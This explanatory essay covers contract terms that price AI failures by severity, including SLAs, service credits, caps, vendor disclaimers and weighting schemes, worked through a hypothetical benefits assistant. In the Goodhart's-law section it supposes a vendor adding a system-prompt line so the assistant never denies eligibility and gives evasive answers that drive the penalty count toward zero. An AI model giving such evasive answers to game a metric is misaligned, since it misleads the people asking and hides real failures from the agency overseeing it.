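# Contract terms that penalize AI failures by severity

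## How a contract can put a price on AI failures

A severity-weighted performance term is a part of a contract that makes some of a supplier's failures cost it more than others. An organization that buys an AI system can use one to set a price for each kind of mistake the system makes. For instance, a hospital (the purchaser) might charge the company that supplies its letter-writing software (the vendor) a little for a wrong appointment time and a great deal for a wrong drug dose.

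To penalize AI failures in a contract, the two sides have to agree on a list of failures, a way to count them and a consequence for each. They usually sort the failures into severity classes, such as minor, major and critical, and treat all failures in a class as equally serious. The weight of a class is the number of points or amount of money the vendor loses for each failure in it.

Contracts for ordinary computer services already penalize failures by severity. For example, *Schedule 10 (Service Levels)*, published on Contracts Finder, the UK government's public register of contracts, sorts incidents into four priorities. A breakdown that stops a large group of users from working is Priority 1, and the supplier has three hours to fix it. A spelling error is Priority 4, and the supplier has five working days. Each minute past the deadline earns the buyer a credit of 0.25%, or twice that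 for the top two priorities. Severe incidents therefore cost the supplier more, both because the deadline comes sooner and because each late minute earns a larger credit. After a failure the contract defines as critical, the buyer may keep the whole period's payment, up to a cap.

The same schedule lists "inability to access data for a single customer" as an example of Priority 4, along with the spelling error. That ranking is reasonable for a computer service, where a failure is serious if it disrupts the buyer's operations. It fits AI systems less well, because an assistant can run all day without interruption and still give one person an answer that causes them to lose their income.

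### The main contract terms

These penalties usually appear in a service-level agreement (SLA), the part of a contract that sets performance targets, how the parties measure them and what happens when a target is missed. A conventional software SLA promises uptime, the share of time that the service is running. An AI model can be running while its answers get worse, so National Law Review's *Contract Architecture* (2026), a guide to drafting agreements with AI vendors, recommends that the SLA also cover error rates, response delays and how long the vendor will support each version of a model.

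When the supplier misses a target, the customer often receives a service credit, which is a reduction in its bill. LegalVision, an Australian law firm, says the parties can make credits larger for severe failures than for minor ones. Its advice is written for suppliers, and it also suggests that they exclude minor failures from credits or give credits only after repeated misses.

Whether the credit is the buyer's only remedy matters a great deal. Practical Law's *Service Level Agreement*, an American template, has the parties specify this in the agreement. Under the Contracts Finder schedule, the credit is normally the buyer's only financial remedy, with exceptions that include deliberate default, loss of government data and failures for which the buyer must compensate third parties. The third-party exception would be very important for an AI system that deals with the public, because its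 worst mistakes affect people who never signed the contract.

Liquidated damages are a sum that the parties fix in advance as compensation for a specified breach. They can look just like a service credit on an invoice, but they are supposed to estimate the buyer's loss, whereas the supplier in the British schedule accepts that a credit is a price adjustment and not an estimate of that loss. Under *11.501 Policy*, a rule in the US federal purchasing regulations, the rate must be a reasonable forecast of the harm, not a punishment or a "negative performance incentive". So a federal agency can't choose a high rate simply to change a vendor's behavior.

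A liability cap is the most a vendor has to pay under the contract, often a share or a multiple of its fees. Some contracts, including the British one, cap service credits separately.

Under outcome-based payment, the buyer pays for each result achieved, such as a resolved customer query, rather than for access or use. This penalizes failures because the vendor earns nothing for them. However, the vendor loses the same fee for a useless answer as for a harmful one, unless the contract also weights failures by severity.

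### An example: the benefits assistant

The following case is invented and its numbers are illustrative. A government agency pays a vendor $50,000 a month for an AI assistant that handles 100,000 queries about benefits, which comes to 50 cents a query. Three things can go wrong:

- The assistant makes a needless handoff. A handoff is the AI system passing a case to a human instead of answering, and it is needless when the assistant could have answered correctly. Each one does $5 of harm, mostly in staff time.
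- The assistant makes a minor error, such as giving the wrong opening hours for an office. Each one does $20 of harm.
- The assistant wrongly tells an eligible person that they do not qualify. Each such refusal does $1,000 of harm, most of it to the person who asked.

The contract caps total penalties at 15% of the monthly fee, or $7,500.

These dollar figures measure harm. The weights are what the vendor pays for each failure, and the agency could set them above or below the harm. The simplest choice is to make them equal. Suppose the assistant gives 100 wrong answers in a month. If all are minor errors, the harm is $2,000. If ten are wrongful refusals and the rest are minor errors, the harm is $11,800. Accuracy is 99.9% in both cases, so a contract that only set an accuracy target would treat them the same. A contract with weights equal to the harm would charge the vendor $2,000 in the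 first case and, because of the cap, $7,500 in the second.

The harm from a single wrongful refusal also equals what the vendor earns from 2,000 queries. The fee depends on how many queries the assistant handles, not on how much is at stake in each one, so the weights have to account for the stakes.

### Who controls the answers

The agency has a contract with the vendor, but the vendor may not have trained the model that writes the answers. Often a model developer, a separate company that has no contract with the agency, trains the model and supplies it to the vendor. *AI Supply Chains* (2025) gives the example of a healthcare app whose maker fine-tunes a large language model developed by another organization, which means training it further on narrower material.

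Government agencies often buy AI this way. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), a memorandum from the White House budget office to federal agencies, describes vendors that resell a developer's model or build it into a larger product. It warns that when an agency buys from such a vendor, the chance of changing the product directly depends on whether the developer will cooperate. The memorandum is about political bias and factual accuracy in language models, but its account of the supply chain applies to other failures too.

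The table lists the main ways to change an assistant's answers and who usually controls each one. This varies by contract, and a company that both trains the model and sells the product controls most of them.

| What shapes the answers | Who usually controls it | Possible use in the benefits assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Training of the underlying model | Model developer | Make the model more likely to admit that it is unsure of a rule |
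| Choice of model and version | Vendor, from what developers offer | Switch to a model that makes fewer eligibility errors |
| Fine-tuning | Vendor, if the developer allows it | Train the model further on the agency's past decisions |
| System prompt (standing instructions that the model receives with every query) | Vendor, sometimes with additions from the purchaser | Require a check of every eligibility condition before a refusal |
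| Filters on questions and answers | Developer and vendor, each with its own | Hold back any answer that denies eligibility |
| Human review | Purchaser or vendor, as the contract provides | Have a caseworker confirm each refusal |

A vendor that can't retrain the model can therefore still do a lot about wrongful refusals. It can use a filter to hold back refusals and have a caseworker read them, without the developer's help. Prompts are less certain to work, because the vendor's instructions apply only within limits that the developer sets. OpenAI, for example, wants its models to follow a "chain of command" that includes its Model Spec, a public document on how the models should behave, and instructions from OpenAI, from businesses that build on its models and from users. The vendor of the benefits assistant would be one of those businesses.

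The vendor can also be penalized for changes it did not make. *AI Supply Chains* notes that a flaw in a developer's model update can spread to every product built on the model, and the vendor might first learn of the flaw from a rise in penalties. Firms see little of the supply chain, in either direction, beyond the companies they contract with directly. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) calls this limit the "accountability horizon", a term from earlier work by Cobbe and colleagues.

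The parties' knowledge is divided in the same way. According to *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026), users know best how they will use a system and what a failure would cost them, but they may not know about weaknesses that someone further up the chain has already found. In the example, the agency knows that a wrongful refusal does $1,000 of harm, and the developer may know which kinds of rules the model tends to misread. By putting a weight in the contract, the agency passes its knowledge of the harm to the vendor as a price. That information doesn't reach the developer unless the vendor writes a similar term into its own contract with the developer.

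Lawyers call passing duties on in this way a flowdown, and the US government has begun to require it for some AI purchases. In 2026 the General Services Administration (GSA), which runs much of the federal government's buying, drafted a clause on how language models must safeguard government data. The law firm Alston & Bird describes a draft that named four roles in the chain and separately defined the companies that develop a model, host it and adapt it to a particular use. GSA later dropped those definitions. The final clause, which took effect in October, requires the contractor to pass its duties down to any subcontractor that designs, develops, deploys or operates the AI for the product, as the law firm Wiley explains in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. These duties concern data protection, so a vendor that wanted its model developer to share the cost of wrong answers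 would have to negotiate that separately.

### Safer products or better scores

Any penalty of this kind depends on a count, and counts become less reliable once money depends on them. This problem is usually called Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The British economist Charles Goodhart made the original remark in 1975, when he wrote about monetary policy that a statistical regularity tends to break down once the authorities use it for control. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) recounts that Keith Hoskin later reworded the remark and Marilyn Strathern popularized it. Strathern was writing about the auditing of British universities, and *'Improving ratings'* (1997) argues that the audits had come to endanger the work they were supposed to check.

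*The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarizes four problems that Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish under Goodhart's law. First, a measure may differ from the goal it stands for, so that pursuing one means partly missing the other. Second, the two may move together in ordinary conditions but diverge at extremes. Third, they may be correlated without one causing the other, in which case improving the measure may not advance the goal. Fourth, someone who knows the rules may game the measure on purpose, as a vendor could under a severity-weighted contract, since it knows the rules it signed.

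In the benefits example, suppose the contract counts every conversation in which the assistant wrongly says that an eligible person does not qualify. The vendor could pay caseworkers to check each refusal before it goes out, so that eligible people learn they qualify. Or it could add one line to the system prompt telling the assistant never to say that someone does not qualify, and to reply instead that eligibility depends on individual circumstances. Either change would bring the count close to zero. The second is far cheaper, but some eligible people would leave without an answer and never apply.

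How much damage this does depends on the size of the failures that the count misses. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form of the law, where pushing the measure too far is useless for the real goal, from a strong form, where it is harmful. They prove that the outcome depends on how the gaps between measure and goal are distributed, and that long-tailed distributions, in which very large gaps are not vanishingly rare, favor the strong form. Their proof concerns optimization in general, not contracts, but severity-weighted terms exist because a few failures are far worse than the rest. Overlooking a wrongful refusal makes the agency's count off by $1,000 of harm, compared with $5 for a needless handoff.

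The agency cannot tell from the contract's own count whether unequal penalties make vendors build safer products or only produce better scores, because the caseworkers and the evasive prompt would look the same in a monthly report. It would need evidence that does not affect the vendor's pay, such as the share of eligible people who asked the assistant and went on to receive the benefit.

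## What AI vendors promise today

AI vendors usually promise that a service will run and respond, but not that its answers will be right. A large customer may negotiate better terms in private, but a purchaser that wants to penalize severe failures will often have to start from the vendor's published standard terms.

### Uptime promises and credits

The online-shopping software company commercetools is unusually explicit that its availability promise does not cover correct output. Its *Standard Service Level Agreement for AI Agents* requires an agent to be available 99.0% of the time. An agent counts as available when it accepts a properly formed request and returns a reply in the right format without a server error. Availability "does not cover output correctness, task success, or latency", so an agent could quote every shopper the wrong price and still meet the target. The agreement also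 excludes changes in the behavior of outside AI models, including their accuracy.

Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, promises 99% availability in its *Service Level Agreement* (2026). The customer gets a credit of 1% of the month's fees for each 1% of availability below that level. Google Cloud's *Gemini Online Inference API on Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform Service Level Agreement* gives businesses that build on Gemini models larger credits, which rise in steps. Google Cloud uses the same steps for its contact-center software, which is closer to what the benefits agency in the example would buy.

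| SLA | Promised uptime | Credit for a miss | Maximum credit | Some exclusions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| commercetools, AI agents | 99.0% | None stated | None stated | Planned maintenance, outside AI models, beta versions |
| Cognition | 99% | 1% of monthly fees per 1% lost | The fees for the affected service | Scheduled maintenance, malicious attacks, failures by the customer's other suppliers |
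| Google Cloud, Gemini models | 99.5% (95% for some models) | 10% of the monthly bill below 99.5%, 25% below 99%, 50% below 95% | 50% of the monthly bill | Most preview features, requests that use Google Search to ground answers, third-party software |
| Google Cloud, contact center | 99.9% | 10% below 99.9%, 25% below 99%, 50% below 95% | 50% of the monthly bill | Most preview features, third-party software, use that departs from the documentation |

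The formulas give very different credits for the same outage. Suppose the benefits assistant, which costs $50,000 a month, is down for 3% of a month, or about 22 hours. The agency would get back $12,500 under either of Google's formulas and $1,000 under Cognition's. If the assistant instead ran all month without an outage but wrongly refused ten eligible people, the agency would get nothing under any of the four SLAs.

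Google counts downtime for Gemini only when more than 5% of requests return server errors for at least five minutes, so one request in 25 could fail all month without Google owing customers anything. Google and Cognition both compensate customers with credit toward future use, not cash, and customers must claim it within 30 days. Google also requires log files as proof.

Some vendors also promise speed. Google Cloud's target for Gemini 2.5 Pro is 60 tokens (short pieces of text) per second for customers that reserve capacity. OpenAI's *Scale Tier for API Customers* combines 99.9% uptime with a target for GPT-5.5 of more than 50 tokens per second, 99% of the time. These speed promises tend to cover older models. According to OpenAI's *Fast mode FAQ*, GPT-6 Astra has no speed guarantee in that mode, while some enterprise customers can get credits when earlier models miss their targets. Speed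 targets do not measure whether answers are correct.

Cognition sorts problems into four severity classes by how much they disrupt the service, as the British schedule does, so ten wrongful refusals by an assistant that otherwise works would probably fall in the lowest class. Unlike the British classes, these carry no financial penalties. Cognition promises "commercially reasonable efforts" to fix a problem in the top class within three hours of responding, and a customer can end the contract if problems in the top two classes repeatedly go unresolved.

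### The "sole and exclusive remedy" clause

Google and Cognition both make the remedies in their SLAs the customer's "sole and exclusive" remedies for missed uptime. A company that breaks a contract ordinarily owes the other side compensation for its loss. Under an exclusive-remedy clause, the customer gives up that claim and gets only the listed remedy, however large the loss. If the 22-hour outage forced the benefits agency to spend $30,000 on overtime for its phone staff, Google's formula would leave $17,500 of that uncovered and Cognition's would leave $29,000.

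Cognition's customers can still terminate if availability falls below 99% for three months in a row or three months out of four, or below 90% in a single month. For customers that depend on the service, the threat of leaving may be worth more than the credits, but it doesn't compensate them for losses they have already suffered.

In these two contracts the clause applies to missed service targets, so it doesn't by itself block a claim over wrong answers. That can change when a purchaser adds accuracy to the SLA. Suppose the agency's contract adds the severity-weighted penalties from the benefits example, capped at $7,500 a month, but keeps a clause that makes SLA credits the only remedy. In a month with 100 wrongful refusals, the harm is $100,000, the vendor pays $7,500, and the agency has no further claim. The agency might have recovered more of its own losses if the contract had promised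 accuracy only outside the SLA.

So a buyer can negotiate penalties for severe failures and end up with less protection than before. To avoid this, the buyer can specify that the penalties don't replace its other remedies, or exempt the most severe class of failures from the clause. The British schedule described earlier similarly makes an exception for failures that oblige the buyer to compensate third parties.

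### What model developers disclaim

Claims over wrong answers usually face a different obstacle, because vendors don't promise that the answers will be right. Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, as of November 2026, the company supplies its models and their outputs "as is" and disclaims any warranty that they are accurate, complete or error-free. The customer must judge whether outputs suit its purpose and whether a human should review them, and must tell its own users not to rely on factual statements without checking them.

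Anthropic's terms bar either side from recovering indirect losses, such as lost profits, and cap other losses at the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months. If the benefits contract had the same cap, the vendor could owe at most $600,000 after a full year, which equals the harm from 600 wrongful refusals, or 50 a month. The agency's protection is weaker than that figure suggests, because it would first have to show that the vendor had broken a promise, and most of the harm falls on applicants, who aren't parties to the contract.

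American courts can set aside a limited remedy that proves worthless in practice, because it has failed to serve its "essential purpose". Anthropic and OpenAI have both written their liability caps to apply even if the customer's other remedies fail in this way.

OpenAI offers slightly more. It warrants that its services will match their documentation in all material respects, but it does not guarantee that outputs will be accurate, and it makes the customer solely responsible for evaluating them. These terms appear in both its public agreement of May 2025 and the version the General Services Administration approved for federal buyers in April 2026.

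In its federal terms, OpenAI dropped mandatory arbitration and the customer's duty to cover OpenAI's legal costs. It also lifted the 12-month cap for fraud and for injury or death caused by its negligence. By default, even a purchaser this large still gets the accuracy disclaimer and, for other claims, the cap. OpenAI's addendum for government customers describes its changes as corrections of terms that conflicted with procurement law, so they aren't evidence that the government bargained over quality and lost.

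An agency could still try to negotiate accuracy terms for a particular purchase and put them in the order form, which takes priority over the rest of OpenAI's agreement. Any terms the agency prints on its own purchase order have no effect.

Microsoft's product terms, as of August 2026, make the customer responsible for the design and use of any AI agent it builds with Microsoft's tools. The terms are stricter for "High-Risk Use", where a failure could cause death, serious injury, or physical or environmental damage. The customer bears that risk and must compensate Microsoft without limit for resulting claims, even claims that Microsoft designed the service negligently. The definition could well cover a hospital whose software might state a wrong drug dose. It probably doesn't cover the benefits agency, because it doesn't mention loss of income.

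All three companies accept responsibility for one kind of bad output, the kind that infringes someone else's intellectual property. Anthropic will defend paying customers against such claims, and its liability cap doesn't apply. OpenAI and Microsoft make comparable commitments, and all three attach conditions. Microsoft, for example, withdraws its protection from customers that disable its content filters. Developers can evidently take responsibility for an output risk when they want to, and they already treat one failure as more serious than the rest. But this risk arises partly from how they trained their models, and it would worry nearly every business customer, whereas the harm from a wrong answer depends much more on who is asking and why.

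A vendor that builds on one of these models can pass the disclaimers on to its customers. Law Insider's *Common use of Anthropic Clause in Contracts* reproduces a clause, found in three software agreements, that binds the vendor's customers to Anthropic's commercial terms and repeats the warning about factual accuracy. If the benefits vendor used this clause, the agency would accept disclaimers from a company it never dealt with. If the vendor promised accuracy instead, it would be unlikely to recover the cost of errors from the model's developer.

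### Software access or a managed service

How much a vendor promises depends largely on what the customer is buying. Faegre Drinker's *Moving from Generative AI to AI Agents* (2026), an article by a US law firm, distinguishes two forms of contract. In the first, the customer subscribes to software and uses it to do its own work. The vendor promises availability, maintenance and support, but disclaims responsibility for the output. In the second, the vendor runs the AI agent itself and sells the finished work, as an outsourcing company does, and is responsible for its quality.

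Faegre Drinker reports that most AI agents are still sold in the first form, with contracts written for ordinary software. It argues that the disclaimers made some sense for chatbots, because customers understood that they had to check the output. They make less sense for agents, which customers buy to avoid doing the work themselves. If staff had to verify each of the benefits assistant's 100,000 monthly answers, for example, the agency would save very little.

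Under a managed service, the parties would set targets for quality, timeliness, volume and resolution time. Uptime would matter much less, since the vendor would have to deliver the work even when its software was down. The vendor would choose how to meet the targets, and it would have a reason to pick the method that prevented the most penalties per dollar spent.

A vendor that sells a service may still not promise results. *Microsoft Product Terms Update* (2026), an analysis by the licensing consultancy SAMexpert, describes a change Microsoft made in August 2026 to its standard terms for consulting work. Microsoft no longer warrants what its consultants hand over, including AI agents, even when the customer has paid for it. It still warrants that the consultants will work with professional care. If they don't, the customer has 90 days to complain, and Microsoft will redo the work or refund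 the price. A separately negotiated agreement can override these defaults.

Between the two forms there are contracts with integrators, companies that build agents inside the customer's own systems out of other firms' tools. Mayer Brown's *Key Contract Issues in Agentic AI Implementation and Integration Deals* (2026), guidance from another law firm, sorts an integrator's possible promises into four kinds:

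- implementation, such as delivering working software by a certain date
- operations, such as uptime and incident response
- agent performance, such as how often the agent completes a task, hands it to a human or has its work redone
- business outcomes, such as lower costs or fewer errors

Severity weights fit best in promises about agent performance, where the parties count individual failures. Promises about business outcomes can miss those failures. Mayer Brown gives the example of a bonus of $50 a month for every second that an integrator cuts from a process, which would reward a quick wrongful refusal as much as a quick correct answer. Faegre Drinker makes a related point that payments based on cost savings can show that an agent is worth its price, but not whether it is accurate.

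### What purchasers ask for and how vendors reply

*AI Deliverables and Liability*, a post by the law firm Morgan Lewis about work that vendors produce with AI, reports that customers increasingly ask for measurable accuracy standards, testing, required human checks, and real remedies for poor work. They usually argue that the vendor chose to use AI, picked the model and is best placed to test the results. The firm finds that the market hasn't settled on one approach. Broad disclaimers remain common for standardized products, but they are under growing pressure where AI is part of a service or does something consequential. These are practitioners' impressions, so they are better evidence of what customers and vendors argue about than of how often customers win.

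Vendors object, first, that AI output is probabilistic, so they can't guarantee that any particular answer will be right. This is true, but a weak objection to most of what buyers want. Uptime is unpredictable too, yet vendors promise a rate and pay when they miss it. A charge for each failure doesn't require perfection either, because vendors can estimate how many failures to expect and include the cost in their prices.

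Their second reply is that results depend on the customer's data and on how the customer uses them. Morgan Lewis proposes a compromise in which each side bears the risks it controls. If the benefits assistant misread a correct eligibility rule, the vendor would pay. The vendor would not pay if the agency had supplied last year's rules, or had agreed to have a caseworker confirm each refusal and then skipped that step. That seems fair, but the parties would have to establish the cause of a failure before anyone pays for it. Mayer Brown suggests that a vendor should get relief for a customer's lapse only if it promptly reported the problem, tried to limit the effects where that was reasonable, and traced the failure to that lapse. It also concedes that many causes are outside any one party's full control.

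The third reply, that liability would be out of proportion to the fees, is much harder to answer. In the benefits example, one wrongful refusal in every 2,000 queries would cause harm equal to the vendor's entire fee. Mayer Brown acknowledges that integrators' fees, too, may be small next to the harm autonomous agents can do, and adds that neither side can model the risk well. The vendor then has to raise its price, insist on a low cap on liability or decline the contract. The agency might reasonably accept a higher price, since the vendor would be taking on losses that otherwise fall on the agency and the people it serves.

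Lawyers usually address the mismatch by varying the liability cap. In the arrangement Morgan Lewis describes, ordinary defects stay under the general cap, and the vendor's first obligation is to fix them. Higher or separate caps can apply to particular risks, such as data protection or regulatory violations. This roughly weights failures by severity, but it does so by legal category, so a wrongful refusal would get a higher cap only if the parties listed it.

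Money may also be the wrong remedy for some failures. At a roundtable that the law firm Loeb held in February 2026, lawyers from several industries discussed service levels for accuracy and said that credits often aren't enough. They suggested that contracts could require vendors to retrain a faulty model and correct its output. A vendor that licenses its model from someone else may be unable to promise retraining, but it could promise to correct the output. In the benefits case, that would mean finding the people the assistant had wrongly turned away.

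Customers can also ask for proof before they start paying. Mayer Brown warns that one successful test shows little, because an agent may handle the same request differently each time. It suggests that the parties agree on a set of test cases and the scores the system must reach before the customer accepts it. The benefits agency would need a separate passing score for eligibility questions, because a system could score well overall and still wrongly refuse people.

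## Sorting failures into classes and giving them weights

Inspectors and large buyers have sorted failures into severity classes for about a century. Buyers of AI systems can borrow a lot from these schemes, though some fit AI errors much better than others.

### Schemes already in use

By the 1920s, the Bell System, which ran most American telephone service for much of the twentieth century, had a formal way to rate the quality of its equipment. *A Method of Rating Manufactured Product* (1928) describes a rating that Bell found useful for equipment and materials entering its plant and for measuring the workmanship of individual operators. In the four-class version that quality-control textbooks still teach, inspectors give 100 demerits for a very serious defect, such as one that makes a unit unfit for service or could injure someone. A serious defect earns 50, a moderately serious one 10,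 and a blemish that doesn't affect how the unit works 1. The inspectors total the demerits in a sample and compare the result with a standard. Managers treated a bad rating as a warning about the factory's work, but it didn't carry a fixed charge.

US federal purchasing rules have three classes and no points. *FAR Overhaul*, the rewritten version of those rules, defines each class by the likely effect of a "nonconformance", meaning a failure to meet the contract's requirements:

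- A critical nonconformance is likely to create unsafe conditions for people who use, maintain or depend on the product or service, or to prevent an agency from carrying out a vital mission.
- A major one is likely to make the product or service fail, or to make it materially less usable for its purpose.
- A minor one has little bearing on use.

The contractor ordinarily gets a chance to fix the problem at its own expense if the schedule allows. If not, the contracting officer, the official responsible for the contract, should normally reject work with a critical or major nonconformance. The officer can accept it for reasons such as urgency, but only after technical staff advise that it is safe and will serve its intended purpose. The government must also get a lower price or something else in return. A more junior office can usually accept minor nonconformances, often with no change in price.

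Many translation buyers score errors with points under Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), a framework in which a reviewer marks each error in a text and gives it a type and a severity. W3C's *MQM Terminology* defines severity by how much the error affects the text's usability. *Preliminary Stage*, a guide to setting up an MQM evaluation, gives default multipliers of 0 for a neutral remark, 1 for a minor error, 5 for a major one and 25 for the most severe. Each type of error also has a weight, which is 1 unless the buyer changes it. The reviewer multiplies the number of errors of each type and severity by the severity multiplier and the type weight, then adds up the results, which are used to calculate a quality score.

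Buyers can also change the multipliers. The European Parliament's *Calculation of Quality Mark* (2024) uses 50 for a minor error, 150 for a major error and 1,500 for a critical error, which makes the text unfit for use. A major error therefore counts as much as three minor ones, and a critical error as much as 30. Under the MQM defaults, those ratios are five and 25.

Reviewers apply MQM to AI translations as well as human ones, so it already serves as a severity scale for AI errors. Medicine has a simpler scale, used in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs for medical text summarisation* (Asgari et al., 2025). Clinicians checked notes that language models wrote from consultations and classed an error as major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment when left uncorrected, and otherwise as minor. Hallucinations, statements with no basis in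 the consultation, appeared in 1.47% of the notes' sentences, and 44% of them were major. Omissions were more common, at 3.45% of the sentences in the transcripts, but only 17% were major. A plain error count would treat the two alike, even though a hallucination was more than twice as likely to be major. The scale doesn't assign weights to major and minor errors, so a hospital using it in a contract would have to choose them.

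The British government's scheme also grades failures, but by how far a supplier falls short of a target. The Cabinet Office's *Model Services Contract* (2023), a template for complex services worth more than £20 million, scores suppliers on key performance indicators (KPIs), such as the share of time a service is available. The UK Government's *Schedule 3 (Performance Levels)* (2025) adapts one of the template's schedules for the Home Office. In an example from that schedule, the target is 99%. A supplier gets one service point for a minor failure (98.0–98.9%), two for a serious failure (97.0–97.9%), three for a severe one (96.0–96.9%) and four for anything below 96%.

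If the supplier misses the same KPI in consecutive periods, the points double from the second miss on, so the order of failures matters. A supplier that falls from 98.5% to 96.5% gets one point and then six, for a total of seven, while one that improves from 96.5% to 98.5% gets three and then two, for a total of five.

The buyer converts the points into service credits. The cap on credits and the limits on other remedies are much like those in the British schedule described earlier. But according to the Cabinet Office's *Model Services Contract Guidance* (2025), the buyer can keep a month's entire service charge if the supplier falls below the lowest threshold on half of its KPIs.

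"Severe" in this scheme means that a rate was far below target, not that a particular failure did much harm. An agency that copied the template and set one KPI for overall accuracy would learn nothing about wrongful refusals. It would need a separate KPI for them. Percentages are also too coarse for a failure that happens ten times in 100,000 queries. *Schedule 2.2a* (2022), from the Scottish Highland Council's data center contract, handles rare events by counting them. The supplier meets its target for the most urgent incidents only if it resolves every one within four hours, and a single miss is a minor failure. The agency could likewise set bands based on the number of wrongful refusals.

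### The weighted score

Except for the federal rules, these schemes all end in a total. When the parties count individual failures, the total is the sum over classes of weight times count:

S = Σ wᵢnᵢ = w₁n₁ + w₂n₂ + …

Here wᵢ is the weight of class i and nᵢ is the number of failures in that class.

Suppose the benefits assistant makes 500 minor errors one month. The next month it makes 490 minor errors and 10 wrongful refusals. It is 99.5% accurate in both months. With weights equal to the harm, the scores are:

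- First month: 500 × $20 = $10,000
- Second month: (490 × $20) + (10 × $1,000) = $19,800

Ten failures out of 500 nearly double the score. The ratio between the weights determines how much worse the second month looks, and existing schemes use very different ratios. The table puts minor errors in the lightest class that carries points and wrongful refusals in the most serious class.

| Weights | Minor error | Wrongful refusal | First month | Second month | Increase |
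|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm in dollars | 20 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 19,800 | 98% |
| Bell demerits | 1 | 100 | 500 | 1,490 | 198% |
| MQM defaults | 1 | 25 | 500 | 740 | 48% |
| European Parliament | 50 | 1,500 | 25,000 | 39,500 | 58% |
| UK service points, one KPI for accuracy with a 99% target | None | None | 0 | 0 | None |

Nobody designed the Bell or MQM weights for benefits advice, so it isn't a flaw that they miss the true ratio of 1 to 50 between a minor error and a wrongful refusal. But an agency that adopted the MQM weights because they were familiar would penalize a wrongful refusal, relative to a minor error, half as much as it should.

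The weights also have to work with the $7,500 monthly cap on penalties. Both scores exceed the cap, so the vendor would pay $7,500 in either month and nothing extra for the ten refusals. 375 minor errors are enough to reach the cap, after which refusals add no penalty.

An agency can avoid this by deciding separately how failures compare and how much money a point is worth. TfL's *Business Operations- Schedule 5 (Service Level Agreement)*, from a contract with London's transport authority, multiplies each month's failure points by a fixed value per point. If the agency gave one point for a minor error and 50 for a wrongful refusal, the two months would score 500 and 990 points. At $5 a point, the vendor would pay $2,500 and $4,950. The second month would again cost the vendor almost twice as much as the first, but the vendor would now pay for only a quarter of the harm.

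### Sums and absolute thresholds

When penalties are added together, fewer minor errors can offset a grave failure. With the example's weights, 1,000 minor errors total $20,000, and so do 500 minor errors plus ten wrongful refusals. A vendor whose system turned away ten more eligible people could offset the added penalty by getting opening hours right 500 more times.

If the weights equal the harm, the agency has little reason to object, because the total harm is the same in both cases. An agency that still objects may have set the weight for refusals too low. Or it may think that some failures shouldn't be traded off against others at all, since the person who loses $1,000 gets nothing back when 50 other people are each spared $20 of trouble. That view is reasonable for a public body, and no choice of weights can fully reflect it.

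The alternative is to set a threshold for the worst class of failure, with a consequence that good performance elsewhere cannot offset. The UK Government's *Schedule 1 (Definitions)* (2022), from a contract for marking national tests in primary schools, requires the supplier to reach 99% on returning marked papers to schools and on delivering the results data by the due date. Falling short is a "Critical Performance Failure", which the British template makes a ground for ending the contract.

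Some contracts set the threshold on total points instead. In one sample clause in Law Insider's *Critical Performance Failure definition*, the trigger is 50 service points in three months. Points of every kind count toward the 50, so a supplier can still offset a grave failure by avoiding small ones. MQM users face the same choice, because a critical error can either count as 25 points or fail the text automatically, according to *Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM)*, an explanation of the framework by the translation software company Localazy.

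One problem with thresholds is that a vendor's incentive to avoid a failure depends on how many it has already had. Suppose the agency could withhold the whole month's fee if there were more than five wrongful refusals. A vendor with five would try very hard to avoid a sixth, but one that already had 30 would have no financial reason to avoid the next.

Luck also matters more when failures are rare. If refusals occur independently and average two a month, the vendor has about a 1.7% chance of exceeding a limit of five in any given month and an 18% chance of doing so at least once in a year. With a limit of zero, the same vendor would breach in 86% of months. AI errors also tend to cluster because one bad update can affect many answers, so extreme months are more likely than in this calculation. A threshold therefore has to allow for bad luck, unless a competent vendor can prevent the failure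 altogether.

A general cap can also cancel the effect of a threshold. The UK Government's *Call-Off Schedule 14 (Performance Levels)* (2025), like the British schedule described earlier, applies its cap on credits even after a critical failure. If the benefits contract worked this way, the agency could withhold only $7,500 of the $50,000 fee. The British buyer can still end the contract or claim damages, which probably worries a supplier more than the withheld money.

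The agency could combine the two designs. It could charge the vendor for each failure according to its weight, so that preventing one more always saves the vendor money, and reserve the right to suspend the assistant or end the contract after a set number of wrongful refusals.

### Who sets the weights

The purchaser usually knows most about the harm, so it should probably propose the weights. But the vendor has to price them before it signs. The Cabinet Office guidance warns buyers that overly demanding KPIs raise costs and that credits shouldn't be punitive.

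Deciding who should be able to change the weights later is harder. The British template used to let buyers reclassify KPIs on their own, but since version 2.2, published in February 2025, both sides must agree to a change. San Diego County's *Schedule 16.8 Fee Reductions* gives the buyer much more power by letting the county decide twice a year, in its sole discretion, which of its contractor's upcoming milestones are critical.

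There is a good case for using something like San Diego's approach for AI, because the agency will discover failures after launch that it didn't foresee. But a vendor that doesn't know next year's weights will charge for the uncertainty. A sensible compromise would be to let the agency move weight between classes on fixed dates while the cap on total penalties stays the same. The vendor would then know the most it could lose, even though the penalties for each class of failure could change.

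The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which pays benefits in Britain, lists the files that carry payments to claimants among the "Business Critical Outputs" in its *Schedule 3 (Performance Levels)* (2023). The parties settle the full list after signing, during the design phase. That gives them time to learn how the system works, but by then the buyer has chosen its supplier and lost some bargaining power.

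The people who ask the assistant about benefits bear most of the harm from its failures but have no part in classifying or weighting them. An agency that counted only its own costs would set the weight for a wrongful refusal far too low. The weight might even be negative, because the agency saves money when an eligible person never applies.

### Disputes over class and cause

In the benefits example, moving one failure from "wrongful refusal" to "minor error" saves the vendor $980, so the vendor will want to dispute borderline cases. If the assistant tells an eligible person that they "probably" don't qualify, the agency would call that a refusal, while the vendor would call it an imprecise answer.

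Definitions based on likely effects leave a lot of room for such arguments. Under the federal rules, the agency could say that a wrongful refusal is critical, since losing income for food or rent may be unsafe for someone who depends on the service. The vendor could answer that one wrong reply in 10,000 barely affects the service's usefulness. The rules partly settle this by having the government's contracting office judge how significant a nonconformance is. A group with members from both sides can help review minor cases, but not critical or major ones.

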